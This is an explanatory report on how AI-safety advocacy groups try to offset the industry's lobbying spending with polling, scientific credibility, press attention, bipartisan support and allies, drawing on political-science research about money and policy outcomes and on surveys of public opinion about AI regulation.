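# Non-monetary sources of influence for advocates of rules on catastrophic AI risk

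## The spending gap and what advocates have instead of money

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or damage on a comparable scale. Since 2023 a small set of nonprofit groups has pressed governments for binding rules to reduce it. Most of those rules would apply to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The companies that build such models employ many more lobbyists than the groups and spend far more on lobbying. The groups have tried to make up the difference with polls, scientists, press coverage, supporters in both parties and alliances with larger organisations. Political scientists have long asked whether such things can substitute for money, and AI policy provided new cases between 2023 and the end of 2026.

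### The advocates and their demands

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the lobbying affiliate of a San Francisco research nonprofit. The Future of Life Institute, also in California, organised the 2023 open letter that asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Encode AI began as a student organisation. ControlAI tries to persuade legislators in London and Washington. Americans for Responsible Innovation was founded in 2023. According to Longterm Wiki's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*, it is a 501(c)(4), a US tax category for nonprofits that may lobby much more freely than charities. The Alliance for Secure AI Action is a smaller group of the same kind.

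These groups belong to one of several factions in American AI politics. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide by Kate Gage, who runs the Higher Ground Institute, lists six: "AI Safety", the AI ethics camp, populists of the left, populists of the right, pragmatists, and the investors and executives of the "Tech Right". The advocates' possible allies are mostly in the other factions and worry about other things.

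The groups agree more on a general direction than on a particular bill, and their proposals range from mild to drastic. Safety standards would require developers to take set precautions before training or releasing a model. Independent testing would let a government body or an outside auditor check the model for dangerous abilities. Incident reporting would require companies to tell an agency when something goes wrong. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress — before Congress reshapes AI* describes New York's RAISE Act, which requires companies to report incidents and publish their safeguards. More drastic proposals include a power to block a release and, at the far end, a pause in frontier development or a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. ControlAI campaigns for the ban, while Americans for Responsible Innovation supports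 measures nearer the mild end.

A federal *Lobbying Report* (2026) that Jeffrey Starr signed in April shows some of his organisation's daily work. The group told Congress about "extreme risks to public safety from uncontrolled superintelligence". It lobbied on more than a dozen bills, including the AI Risk Evaluation Act, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act and several on the export of advanced chips. It also sought funding for research on keeping AI under control and for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests models.

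### How large the gap is

The clearest count of industry lobbying comes from Issue One, which campaigns against money in politics and uses the companies' own filings. Its *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) puts federal lobbying by 11 technology companies and their trade associations at $41.8 million for January to June 2026, 10 per cent more than a year earlier. Six of those companies (Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI) paid 324 lobbyists in the second quarter, or about three for every five members of Congress. Alphabet alone paid 111. Spending was fairly even across the half-year. Issue One's *Reeling From Major Lawsuit Losses, Big Tech Injects Huge Sums* (2026) puts the combined total for January to March at $20 million.

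Figures for the advocates are less complete. The congressional-data service Legis1 counts $2.81 million of lobbying by Americans for Responsible Innovation since April 2024. Congress.wiki's *Future of Life Institute* lists about $450,000 in that group's lobbying filings through March 2026, all through the law firm Dentons.

| Organisation | Period | Disclosed federal lobbying | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|
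| Meta | April–June 2026 | nearly $6 million | Issue One |
| Alphabet | April–June 2026 | $5.3 million | Issue One |
| Microsoft | April–June 2026 | about $3 million | Issue One |
| Anthropic | April–June 2026 | $1.97 million | Issue One |
| Nvidia | April–June 2026 | $1.25 million | Issue One |
| OpenAI | April–June 2026 | $1.2 million | Issue One |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | April 2024 to early 2026 | $2.81 million | Legis1 |
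| Future of Life Institute | all filings to March 2026 | about $450,000 | Congress.wiki |

At its second-quarter rate of about $66,000 a day, Meta spent as much in roughly six weeks as Americans for Responsible Innovation did in two years. Americans for Responsible Innovation averaged about $350,000 a quarter. If ten advocacy groups each spent that much, which is a generous assumption, their combined spending would be about a sixth of that of the companies and associations Issue One tracked.

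The gap persisted in the third quarter. Meta spent another $5.9 million on lobbying, the most of any big technology firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), from the investigative arm of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million combined, up 23 per cent on the previous quarter. That increase implies a second-quarter figure near $6.1 million, but Issue One's numbers for the same three companies add up to $4.4 million. The two organisations evidently count differently, perhaps in how they treat fees to outside firms, so their figures can't be combined to show a trend.

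All these numbers come from reports filed under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. Each quarter, lobbying firms and organisations with their own lobbyists report their total lobbying income or expenses to the nearest $10,000. They list the issues and bills, the chambers and agencies they contacted, and each lobbyist's name and past government posts. They do not divide the money among issues, and they do not have to say which side of a bill they took. Meta's $6 million therefore covers children's online safety and much else besides AI. The other side's totals also include other issues. Americans for Responsible Innovation, for example, has lobbied on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law about intimate images and deepfakes. Some filers name no issue at all. Legis1 found two reports from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund, whose parent network funds AI safety work, that each listed $110,000 for the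 second quarter of 2026 and left the subject blank. The federal reports mostly leave out advertising, grants to think tanks and lobbying in state capitals.

Spending on AI lobbying is hard to measure. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) reports that lobbying firms earned a record $37.2 million from AI-related work in the last quarter of 2025. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports over $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 per cent from a year earlier. That implies about $39 million in the first quarter of 2025, more than the supposed record, so the definition of AI-related work probably widened between the two reports. Keyword searches are also unreliable. In *Feeling the Elephant*, the blogger cainhillier looked for lobbying on preemption, a federal law or order that overrides state laws on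 the same subject, and found that nearly all the earlier filings concerned financial institutions. These problems make the exact spending ratio uncertain but don't change its order of magnitude.

Not all company money opposes the advocates. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards, among other subjects, in the second quarter. The company has also publicly called for more regulation. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI Action, therefore overstated the gap when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". But Anthropic sells frontier models, and what it wants from a bill can differ from what ControlAI wants.

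Industry outspends advocates on lobbying, but the gap reversed in campaign spending for the 2026 elections. By 6 November, super PACs on the safety and populist side had spent $44.4 million, against $27.9 million on the industry side, according to Gage's tally. Super PACs are committees that may spend without limit on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them.

Access to policymakers is harder to measure in dollars. Issue One notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the investor Marc Andreessen all received seats on a White House advisory council on AI. Companies also have assets other than money, including technical staff and the investment that politicians want in their districts.

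### Five assets and how each could move a legislator

Here, an asset is anything other than money that can influence a political decision. The advocates have relied on five, each of which works on a different kind of legislator.

Public support influences politicians when they fear losing votes. A majority in a poll gives them little reason for that fear unless some voters would switch candidates over the issue. Political scientists call this salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they vote, as distinct from which side they favour. The blogger danieleth argues in *Public First changes the AI Super PAC Landscape* that politicians face an awkward choice when voters are on one side and large donors on the other, but that voters decide the matter once donors line up on both sides. He adds that a visible fight between rich committees makes the issue more salient, which again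 favours whichever side the public is on. The argument is plausible, but it makes public support partly dependent on money, which it was supposed to replace.

Scientific credibility gives advocates influence because few legislators can judge for themselves whether a model might help someone build a weapon, so they look for people who can. A well-known researcher with no product to sell has an advantage in advising them, but the companies compete to do the same. Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) cites academics who say AI lobbyists gain an edge over impartial policy groups by presenting their visits as education. The lobbyists can also make many more visits. Public Citizen's *Generative Influence* counts over 3,500 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, a quarter of all federal lobbyists.

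Press attention puts an issue on the agenda, the short list of problems that officials are dealing with. It often comes quickly and is often brief. AI risk received plenty of it in September 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) recounts that an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning of existential risk that went viral, and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called on the industry to slow down. On 29 September leading executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump. That same month Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills.

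Cross-party appeal makes it easier for politicians to defend their votes. A Republican who votes to regulate an industry that the party's leaders favour can point to other Republicans who did the same, and a Democrat can answer the charge of partisanship. It also helps bills pass the US Senate, where most need 60 of 100 votes. Advocates have deliberately sought support from both parties. Americans for Responsible Innovation helped to organise a letter against a federal ban on state AI rules. According to Longterm Wiki, the 260 state lawmakers who signed it were 130 Republicans, 129 Democrats and one independent. Starr's six lobbyists included Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman, and former aides to the Democrats Nancy Pelosi and Richard Blumenthal.

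Allies bring organised members. A union or a parents' network can fill a hearing room, telephone an office from inside the district and remember the vote two years later, none of which a research nonprofit with a few dozen staff can do. In return, allies get a say in what the campaign is about. In spring 2026 a group of advocacy organisations urged Democrats to refuse help from Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* quotes a passage from their appeal that lists rising costs, harm to children, jobs, deepfakes and concentrated corporate power, but not catastrophic risk.

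### From attention to law

A proposal has to pass through six stages before it changes what a company does. Officials must first put the problem on their agenda. Someone then writes a bill that specifies which companies it covers and what they must do. A committee considers the bill and may amend it or take no action. The full chamber votes, and in most American legislatures a second chamber repeats the process. A president or governor then signs or vetoes the bill. Finally, an agency needs staff, money and the will to enforce the law, which is why an advocacy group would have a lobbyist work on the budget of a testing office.

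Most of these stages contain a veto point, where one person or body can stop the bill. Supporters have to get past every veto point, while opponents need to hold only one. Political scientists call this the status quo advantage, and it explains much of the gap between what legislators discuss and what they enact. In October 2026 POGO cited a count of at least 99 AI-related bills in the current Congress, about half of them aimed at reducing harms. The advantage goes to whichever side opposes a new law, so it can also help advocates. When companies want a new federal law to override state laws, they must clear every stage, and advocates need only block the bill at one. Congress rejected such preemption twice in 2025, as Legis1 notes.

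Opponents can also win without killing a bill. Issue One accuses Meta of trying to insert language into the Kids Online Safety Act that would have given the industry immunity from child-safety lawsuits. If that had worked, a popular bill could have passed with its effect partly reversed, and it would still have counted as a success for the parents in a tally of enacted bills.

An asset can succeed at one stage and be useless at the next. In a hypothetical case, a poll finds that 75 per cent of a state's voters want AI companies to report serious incidents within three days. A senator in a close race reads it and introduces a bill. The bill goes to a committee whose chair won the last election by 40 points. The chair has seen the same poll, but no voter in that district will change their vote over incident reporting, and a data centre there employs 300 people. The chair never schedules a hearing.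 More polling would not change that, but a union local with 2,000 members in the district might.

### Judging whether an asset made the difference

An asset converts when it changes whether a law passes or what the law says. To check for conversion in a particular fight, a researcher needs to know which of the five assets the advocates actually held, how much their opponents spent and through which channel, and what the advocates first asked for, in enough detail to compare it with what became law. A bill that passes after losing its testing requirement is a partial conversion at best. A veto followed a year later by a narrower law is harder to classify, because the first campaign may have helped the second.

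Other factors could also explain why a law passed. The largest companies may have decided they could live with it, in which case the polls made no difference. One party may have controlled every point where opponents could block the bill. The sponsor may have cared about the subject before hearing from any advocate, or have been running for higher office. A focusing event, meaning a sudden and visible incident such as a death or a major hack, may have produced a result that campaigners later credited to themselves. Advocates also had substantial money of their own from February 2026, when Anthropic gave $20 million to a nonprofit that backs AI safety candidates, so their later victories are weaker evidence that other sources of influence can replace money.

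## What political science finds about money and policy outcomes

Political scientists have looked for decades for a link between money and policy outcomes and have had trouble finding one. The link matters for AI rules because the companies lead in lobbying, and if money reliably bought policy, that lead would settle most fights in advance. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues, is the most thorough search, and it found that knowing which side had more money barely helps predict which side won. The finding is solid, but readers can easily infer too much from it.

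### Ninety-eight ordinary fights

Baumgartner and colleagues wanted a sample of everything lobbyists work on, because most writing on lobbying starts from scandals or famous bills, which are unusual. They drew organisations from federal lobbying reports, with more active ones more likely to be chosen, and asked an in-house lobbyist at each to name the federal issue they had dealt with most recently. This produced 98 issues, ranging from major ones, such as permanent normal trade relations with China, to obscure ones, such as what Medicaid pays social workers in nursing homes. The team interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and followed every issue for four years.

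They then sorted the participants into 214 sides. A side is everyone who wants the same outcome, whether or not they work together, and it can include officials. About 40 per cent of the 2,221 advocates in the study worked in government. Typically, one side wanted a change and another defended existing policy.

For each organisation, the team recorded lobbying spending, campaign contributions, membership, financial assets and "covered officials", meaning lobbyists who had held a senior government job within the past two years. They also counted each side's allies in government. A side that opposed a change counted as winning if the policy stayed the same. The correlations below are for outcomes after four years.

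| Resource | Correlation with winning, single organisations | Correlation with winning, whole sides | Issues won by the side with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying spending | .01 | .07 | 52% |
| Campaign contributions | .01 | .09 | 47% |
| Covered officials | .06 | .10 | 55% |
| Members | −.04 | .01 | 53% |
| Business assets | .05 | .10 | 48% |
| Allies among committee leaders and senior agency officials | – | .17 | 56% |
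| Allies among party leaders or in the White House | – | .13 | 45% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the resource predicted the result perfectly, and 0 that it predicted nothing. The .07 for lobbying spending means that a side's spending accounts for about 0.5 per cent of the variation in who won. Among the correlations for whole sides, only the .17 for committee leaders and senior agency officials is statistically significant, and it is also small. Large memberships, which advocates often hope will make up for a lack of money, predicted success no better than money did.

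One of the 98 issues was a 3 per cent federal tax on telephone bills, introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. Telephone companies wanted to abolish it. They had money, a former White House counsel as their lobbyist, almost 100 allied groups, public support and no organised opponent. The House passed their bill in 2000 with two votes against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and the session ran out. By the next Congress the budget surplus had gone and the bill was dead. Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) note in *Does Money Buy Power?*, an earlier paper from the same project, that part of the tax ended only after a series of court rulings six years later.

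The telephone companies' failure was typical. After two years, policy had not changed on 68 of the 98 issues, and after four years it still had not changed on 58. Policy changed significantly on 27 of the other 40 issues and modestly on 13. Lobbying on most of the issues had begun before the study's first two-year window and continued after it.

### Rich and poor on the same side

Part of the explanation is that rich organisations rarely fight poor ones directly. *The Political Role of Business Leaders* (Hersh 2023), a review of the research, reports that business pays for about 85 per cent of lobbying at both state and federal level. But Baumgartner and colleagues found businesses on opposing sides of most issues, often allied with much poorer groups. Telephone companies recruited consumer groups to make their tax cut more appealing, and drug makers joined AIDS activists to ask for money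 for medicines. Everyone on a side gets the same result, so when a side includes both rich and poor organisations, an organisation's own budget can't predict much about whether it wins.

Citizen groups are also more prominent than one would expect from their budgets. These groups, which include most AI safety groups, lobby for causes unconnected to their members' jobs or businesses. Leech and colleagues found that citizen groups made up about 14 per cent of registered lobbying organisations but 26 per cent of the groups that other participants named as major players. Individual businesses made up over 40 per cent of registered organisations but only 15 per cent of the major players.

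Still, the near-zero averages hide an effect of resources that matters for AI. Baumgartner and colleagues combined ten measures of resources into an index and subtracted the opponents' score from each side's own. Only 19 issues were badly unbalanced. On seven of them the defenders of existing policy were much richer, and they won six. On the other 12 the side that wanted change was much richer, and policy changed on five. These numbers are small, but the team's statistical model gives similar results. In the model, moving from the 20th percentile of relative resources to the 80th raised a defending side's chance of success over two years from 76 to 94 per cent, and a challenger's from 17 to 32 per cent. After four years the effect was weaker for defenders and had disappeared for challengers.

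The president mattered more than any of this. With the administration pushing for change, the defenders' chance of keeping existing policy for two years fell from 88 to 29 per cent. With the administration against change, the challengers' chance fell from 24 to 6 per cent. A dispute over AIDS drugs for Africa shows how much a president can offset a lack of money. Activists wanted to let manufacturers make generic versions without paying the patent holders. One activist group, ACT UP, had no lobbyists and, according to its website, no paid staff. It faced the drug industry's trade association, one of the richest lobbies in Washington. After Congress dropped the proposal, President Clinton put it into effect by executive order.

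The study's sampling method favoured matters before Congress and probably missed narrow regulatory disputes, where companies may do best. Its data also predate *Citizens United*, the 2010 Supreme Court decision that allowed independent groups to spend without limit on elections. Members of the original team have since revisited the 98 issues in Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues' *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to see whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained ground.

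### How a real effect disappears from the data

Lobbying could be effective even if a perfect measurement showed zero correlation between spending and policy outcomes. Suppose an industry opposes 200 bills, 100 weak and 100 strong. If it did nothing, 20 of the weak bills and 60 of the strong ones would pass. The industry ignores the weak bills and spends $1 million fighting each strong one, which cuts the number of strong bills that pass from 60 to 25, close to the 20 weak bills that pass.

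| | Spending per bill | Would pass without lobbying | Actually pass | Industry wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 weak bills | $0 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 100 strong bills | $1 million | 60 | 25 | 75 |

A researcher who knows only the spending and the results sees an industry that won 80 per cent of the time when it spent nothing and 75 per cent when it spent $1 million. The correlation between spending and winning is −.06, well within the range that Baumgartner and colleagues found. Yet the spending stopped 35 bills. The researcher cannot know this, because nobody can observe which bills would have passed without lobbying.

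If the bills' supporters also spend enough to cancel the industry's effect, 60 of the strong bills pass, the same number as if nobody had spent anything. Either side would lose 35 more fights if it stopped spending while the other continued, even though both appear to have wasted their money. Something like this happened in the 98 issues, where the resources for change and the resources against it rose together, with a correlation of about .4.

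Money can also affect policy before there is an open conflict to study. One lobbyist told Baumgartner's team that a close ally in Congress had voted as the lobbyist wanted but had refused to press colleagues to do the same, which the voting record would not show. The lobbyist said the ally wanted donations from business, especially high-tech companies.

The team's later paper on business, *Assessing Business Advantage in Washington Lobbying* (Hojnacki, Marchetti and colleagues, 2015), found that business had no advantage when opposed and was less likely than citizen groups to get what it wanted. In the rare cases where nobody else took an interest, business did much better than other unopposed groups. Marie Hojnacki said the team had been "pretty convinced" it would find a general advantage, according to Penn State's *Businesses don't always get what they want*. Against citizen groups, business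 had about an even chance over the full period and won about a quarter of the time over a shorter one. Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015), in *Interest group success in the European Union*, similarly argue that business does worse than citizen groups overall but can protect its interests where few groups disagree or the European Parliament has a limited role.

Finally, existing policy reflects the results of earlier fights. Baumgartner and colleagues give the example of student loans, which at the time private banks issued and the federal government guaranteed. The banks only needed each new Congress to leave this arrangement in place, and it stayed in place. A researcher who counts new victories will miss most of the banks' power. Sunlight Foundation's *Who has a say in Washington* (2014) includes a similar warning from a scholar who studied enacted policy changes, that the main advantage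 of business may lie in preventing change, which a list of changes can't show.

AI differs here in that there was little existing law on frontier models for companies to have shaped. Companies start ahead because the default is no rules, and they would have had that advantage even if they had spent nothing.

### Studies that isolate the effect of money

Researchers can get around the missing data by randomly varying the money, or knowledge of it, as Kalla and Broockman (2016) did in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In summer 2013 a liberal group, CREDO Action, was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked 191 House offices, all of one party, to meet about a dozen of the group's local members, all of whom had donated to political campaigns. The emails to the offices were nearly identical, except that a randomly chosen third described the attendees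 as donors and the rest described them as constituents.

Eight of the 64 offices that knew about the donations (12.5 per cent) made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available to meet, compared with three of the other 127 (2.4 per cent). With so few cases, the exact ratio is uncertain, but chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The two groups were about equally likely to grant some kind of meeting, so donors mainly gained access to more senior people. The emails never claimed that anyone had given to the representative in question, so the effect did not depend on an explicit exchange of favours.

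The experiment could not show whether access changes policy. Nine representatives signed on to the bill during the study, the same proportion of each group, and the bill never came to a vote. Hersh describes another careful test, in which Fowler and colleagues looked at very close elections. A company's market value was no higher after a candidate it had donated to narrowly won than after such a candidate narrowly lost. This suggests investors did not think the donations would benefit the companies much.

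Karam Kang's work on energy lobbying suggests why companies keep paying for it anyway. Kang estimated that lobbying only slightly changes the chance that a given energy provision becomes law, but these provisions are worth so much to the companies that even a slight change is worth more than the lobbying costs. An effect that small would be very hard to detect in a study of 98 issues. A safety group gets no such financial return, so it can't justify its lobbying budget in the same way.

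### Whose wishes become policy

Gilens and Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about interest groups. They took 1,779 questions from 1981 to 2002 in which pollsters asked Americans whether they favoured a particular federal policy change, and checked whether each change happened within four years.

They compared three possible influences. For the average citizen they used the views of people at the middle of the income scale. For economic elites they used people at the 90th percentile, with household incomes of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. To measure interest groups, they took the organisations on *Fortune* magazine's "Power 25" lists of the strongest Washington lobbies and added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. They then calculated

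net alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1),

where F is the number of groups in favour and O the number opposed, with lukewarm groups counting as half. The logarithm makes each additional group on a side matter less than the one before.

| Influence | Coefficient when tested alone | Coefficient when tested together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | .64 | .03 |
| Economic elites | .81 | .76 |
| Interest groups | .59 | .56 |

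Each measure runs from 0 to 1, so .56 means that going from the most hostile line-up of groups to the most friendly raises the chance of adoption by about 56 percentage points. Public opinion seems to matter a great deal when tested alone, but its estimated effect shrinks in the joint test because average and affluent Americans mostly want the same things (correlation .78), and policy follows the affluent where they differ. When Gilens and Page split the interest groups by type, business groups had substantial influence and mass-membership groups had little or none. All three influences together explained only about 7 per cent of the variation in outcomes.

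Other scholars have disputed the finding about the rich. Hersh summarises reanalyses by Branham and colleagues, Enns, and Lax and colleagues, who found that the middle class and the affluent agree on about 90 per cent of policies, and that the affluent win only slightly more often when the two disagree. Many disagreements are over social policy, where the affluent are more liberal. Several of these scholars see a bias towards existing policy, with Congress failing to pass measures that people at every income level want. This work seriously challenges the idea of rule by the rich, but it does not affect the coefficient for interest groups. On either account, majority support alone does little to get a bill passed.

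Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* offers a way to reconcile Gilens and Page's finding that lobbying groups matter a lot with Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that resources predict little. More than 10,000 organisations pay for federal lobbying each year, and most go unnoticed. Gilens and Page measured the few that can be active everywhere at once, while Baumgartner and colleagues studied a much wider population. To rank among the top 100 business lobbies in 2009, an organisation had to spend $4.93 million in 2012 dollars. For other organisations the threshold was $940,000. Americans for Responsible Innovation, at about $1.4 million a year, would be near the lower threshold after inflation, and Meta now spends several times the higher one.

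The top-tier theory can't be the whole answer, because Baumgartner and colleagues also counted "Power 25" groups and found that having more of them on a side did not help. But the two studies treat opponents differently. Gilens and Page subtracted the groups against a proposal from those in favour. Baumgartner and colleagues' "Power 25" count ignored who was on the other side, and on 17 issues these powerful groups were fighting each other. When Baumgartner and colleagues did subtract the opponents' resources, they found a modest effect, so the two studies are closer than their reputations suggest.

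### Quiet politics

Neither study separates issues that voters follow from issues that only specialists follow in its main results. Pepper Culpepper built a theory on that difference. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010), the chapter that sums up his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, he argues that the more the public cares about an issue, the less business can exercise disproportionate influence over it. His main evidence comes from the rules on company takeovers in Europe and Japan. Few voters follow takeover law, so politicians leave it to people who understand it, most of whom work for companies. If the press makes the subject a public concern, politicians start to worry about voters and the companies' expertise counts for less.

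A decade later, after populist parties had made politics louder, Culpepper (2021) reconsidered the theory in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*. He concluded that quiet politics persisted and that populists in office made backroom deals as other politicians did. But business had lost some of its advantages, because populist voters distrust experts and elites and because companies have become more divided. When the British government decided to impose structural reforms on large banks after the financial crisis, each bank began defending its own interests. Individual companies, especially the technology giants, now matter more than the associations that used to represent whole industries. Their strength comes partly from a country's dependence on their investment, and it varies by industry. Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary, for example, imposed heavy taxes on foreign banks while it courted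 German carmakers.

Business can also win fights that attract wide public attention. In Switzerland, a united business lobby helped to defeat an inheritance tax in a popular vote by presenting it as a threat to small firms. Culpepper now doubts that publicity restrains business as well as it did, because it works only if voters see roughly the same news, and many no longer do.

Gilens and Page cite earlier work finding that federal policy matched majority opinion about two-thirds of the time, though some of that agreement is coincidence. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips compared policies in U.S. states with what most residents wanted. They found frequent mismatches, but a closer match on issues that received more public attention.

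Yet across the 98 issues, Baumgartner and colleagues found almost no correlation between an issue's salience and policy change (.04 after two years and .11 after four). Publicity can make the contest fairer by weakening business, but it can also bring in new opponents, and sometimes the political parties, so a new law does not become much easier to pass.

### What to expect for AI rules

Rules on frontier AI began as the kind of issue on which, according to this research, challengers are least likely to win. The subject is technical, few people vote on it, the advocates want something new and their opponents have far more money. Most of the advocates' bills will probably fail in any two-year Congress, so a single failure is weak evidence that a source of influence is worthless. Whether the president or governor supports a bill will probably matter more than the difference in lobbying budgets.

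Companies are likely to have the most influence over a bill's details. Voters may notice whether an AI safety bill passes, but hardly any will notice how it defines a covered model or what it exempts. If quiet politics works here as it did in takeover law, popular bills are likely to lose their most burdensome provisions before a final vote. The Hojnacki results suggest that it helps to have someone present who objects, even someone with little money. An AI company that disagrees with the others might help more, since it also brings money and expertise.

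Advocates should do best when defending existing law, as in the fights over preemption, and publicity should help them there. But most proposals fail anyway, so stopping a federal override is weaker evidence that polls or allies influence policy than passing a new law would be.

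## Polling majorities and how much voters care

Large majorities of Americans support rules for AI, including rules against catastrophic risks, though these majorities are smaller than the highest published numbers. Very few Americans call AI the issue that decides their vote, and majority support seems to do little for a bill that voters aren't following. The voters who do care strongly about AI are mostly worried about power bills and jobs.

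### Support for regulation and support for catastrophic-risk measures

Most polls ask about AI regulation in general. Fox News (2026) had a Democratic and a Republican firm interview 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a national voter file, on 15–18 May 2026. Forty per cent said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37 per cent said it was very urgent. Eighty per cent said regulation should put protecting the public interest first, while 19 per cent chose promoting innovation. Someone who wants labels on deepfakes and someone who wants to halt frontier training could both give these answers.

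*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup poll in which 80 per cent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9 per cent preferred speed. But the question combined AI safety with data security, which is popular in its own right, and the word "maintain" may have suggested that such rules already existed. Gallup also found that 72 per cent wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release, while only 48 per cent wanted the government to do it.

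A University of Maryland survey is evidence that people accept mandatory testing of AI, but not that they want it because of catastrophic risk. In the Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 79 per cent of 1,202 adults interviewed from 30 July to 7 August 2025 wanted AI programs to pass a government test before use. The question concerned software that makes decisions about things like hiring, loans and medical care, and the test would check for bias, illegality and security flaws.

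The most detailed source is the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a survey of 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026. The institute, which favours regulation, published the survey's full wording in its *AI Toplines* (2026).

| Measure | How the institute asked | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| A guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful systems | Agree or disagree | 86% | 6% |
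| Congress should address the "serious risk of losing control" | Agree or disagree | 84% | 7% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | Agree or disagree | 82% | 8% |
| A bill requiring safety tests before release | Support or oppose, after an argument from each side | 71% | 13% |
| Required rather than voluntary government review | Choice of two | 65% | 22% |
| A law to make the federal AI testing office permanent | Support or oppose, after an argument from each side | 64% | 17% |
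| Shared safety standards with other countries | Support or oppose, after an argument from each side | 55% | 26% |

Another survey, by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, asked 1,000 registered voters in late September 2026 about superintelligence without attaching any condition about control. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 58 per cent opposed companies building it and 61 per cent thought people would have little or no control over it.

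### What happens when the wording changes

The three most popular items in the table all asked people to agree or disagree with a statement. Survey researchers distrust this format because of agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, especially on subjects they have not thought about. A pollster can measure this bias by giving half the sample the opposite statement. Suppose 82 per cent agree that companies must prove control before building smarter-than-human AI, and 8 per cent disagree. If 25 per cent of the other half agree that companies should be free to build it without such proof, then about 17 per cent of people (25 minus 8) seem to be agreeing with whichever version they hear.

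Another problem with the off-switch item is that it mentions no cost. Hardly anyone would oppose a switch that cost nothing and always worked. In the loss-of-control item, respondents are told that the risk is serious and then asked whether Congress should deal with it, so anyone who doubts that the risk is serious has no clear way to answer.

Support is lower when pollsters include objections. The AI Policy Institute gave a supporting and an opposing argument for each of eight proposals, and support ranged from 55 to 71 per cent. These proposals differ from those in the agree-or-disagree items, so the difference in support is not an exact measure of agreement bias. Still, opposition never rose above 26 per cent, so friendly wording alone is unlikely to explain the majorities.

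The Maryland researchers tested this more thoroughly by giving people a briefing and arguments from both sides, which experts on each side had reviewed. Between 59 and 69 per cent found the arguments against regulating decision-making AI convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation. But 77 to 84 per cent found the arguments in favour convincing, and nearly four in five ended up supporting the tests. This is good evidence that support can survive a fair debate. In a real campaign, though, the side with more money can repeat its argument far more often.

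The alternative on offer can matter more than the arguments. In a forced-choice question, people must pick between two policies or say they are unsure. The AI Policy Institute described a temporary ban on building systems more powerful than today's, to last until research showed that they would be safe. It then compared the ban with two different alternatives:

| Alternative to the ban | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative | Not sure |
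|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation of AI systems | 63% | 17% | 19% |
| Required safety and security measures | 21% | 66% | 13% |

Support for the ban dropped by 42 points, although the ban itself did not change. Both results make sense if most people like safeguards best, a ban second and no regulation least. An advocate who quotes the 63 per cent as demand for a pause is therefore misusing it, and the AI Policy Institute interprets the number mainly as a rejection of having no rules. But the 21 per cent doesn't show that voters would reject a pause, because if Congress were choosing between a pause and no regulation, the 63 per cent would be the relevant figure.

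In the same survey, respondents preferred required safeguards to no regulation by 78 to 8 per cent. The institute says it paired most options with their strongest objection, but it did not do so for that question. Respondents read that safeguards would stop people using AI to make bioweapons and stop AI evading human control, but they did not read about any benefit of leaving companies alone, such as faster medical research, or any drawback of the safeguards. The 71 per cent support for pre-release testing is a better guide to support for a real bill, because those respondents had read that testing might slow innovation and give the government too much control.

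In a survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research on 3–7 April 2026, a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China (Swartz, 2026, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). Opponents of regulation often warn that strict rules would let China take the lead. Most voters in an earlier survey by the firm wanted to keep that lead, so the argument appeals to something they care about. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the proposal for shared international standards was the only one whose opposing argument mentioned China, and it had the least support. But voters may dislike international agreements for other reasons. The Fox News poll found them split 51 to 49 on whether to coordinate AI regulation with other countries.

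### Who pays for the poll

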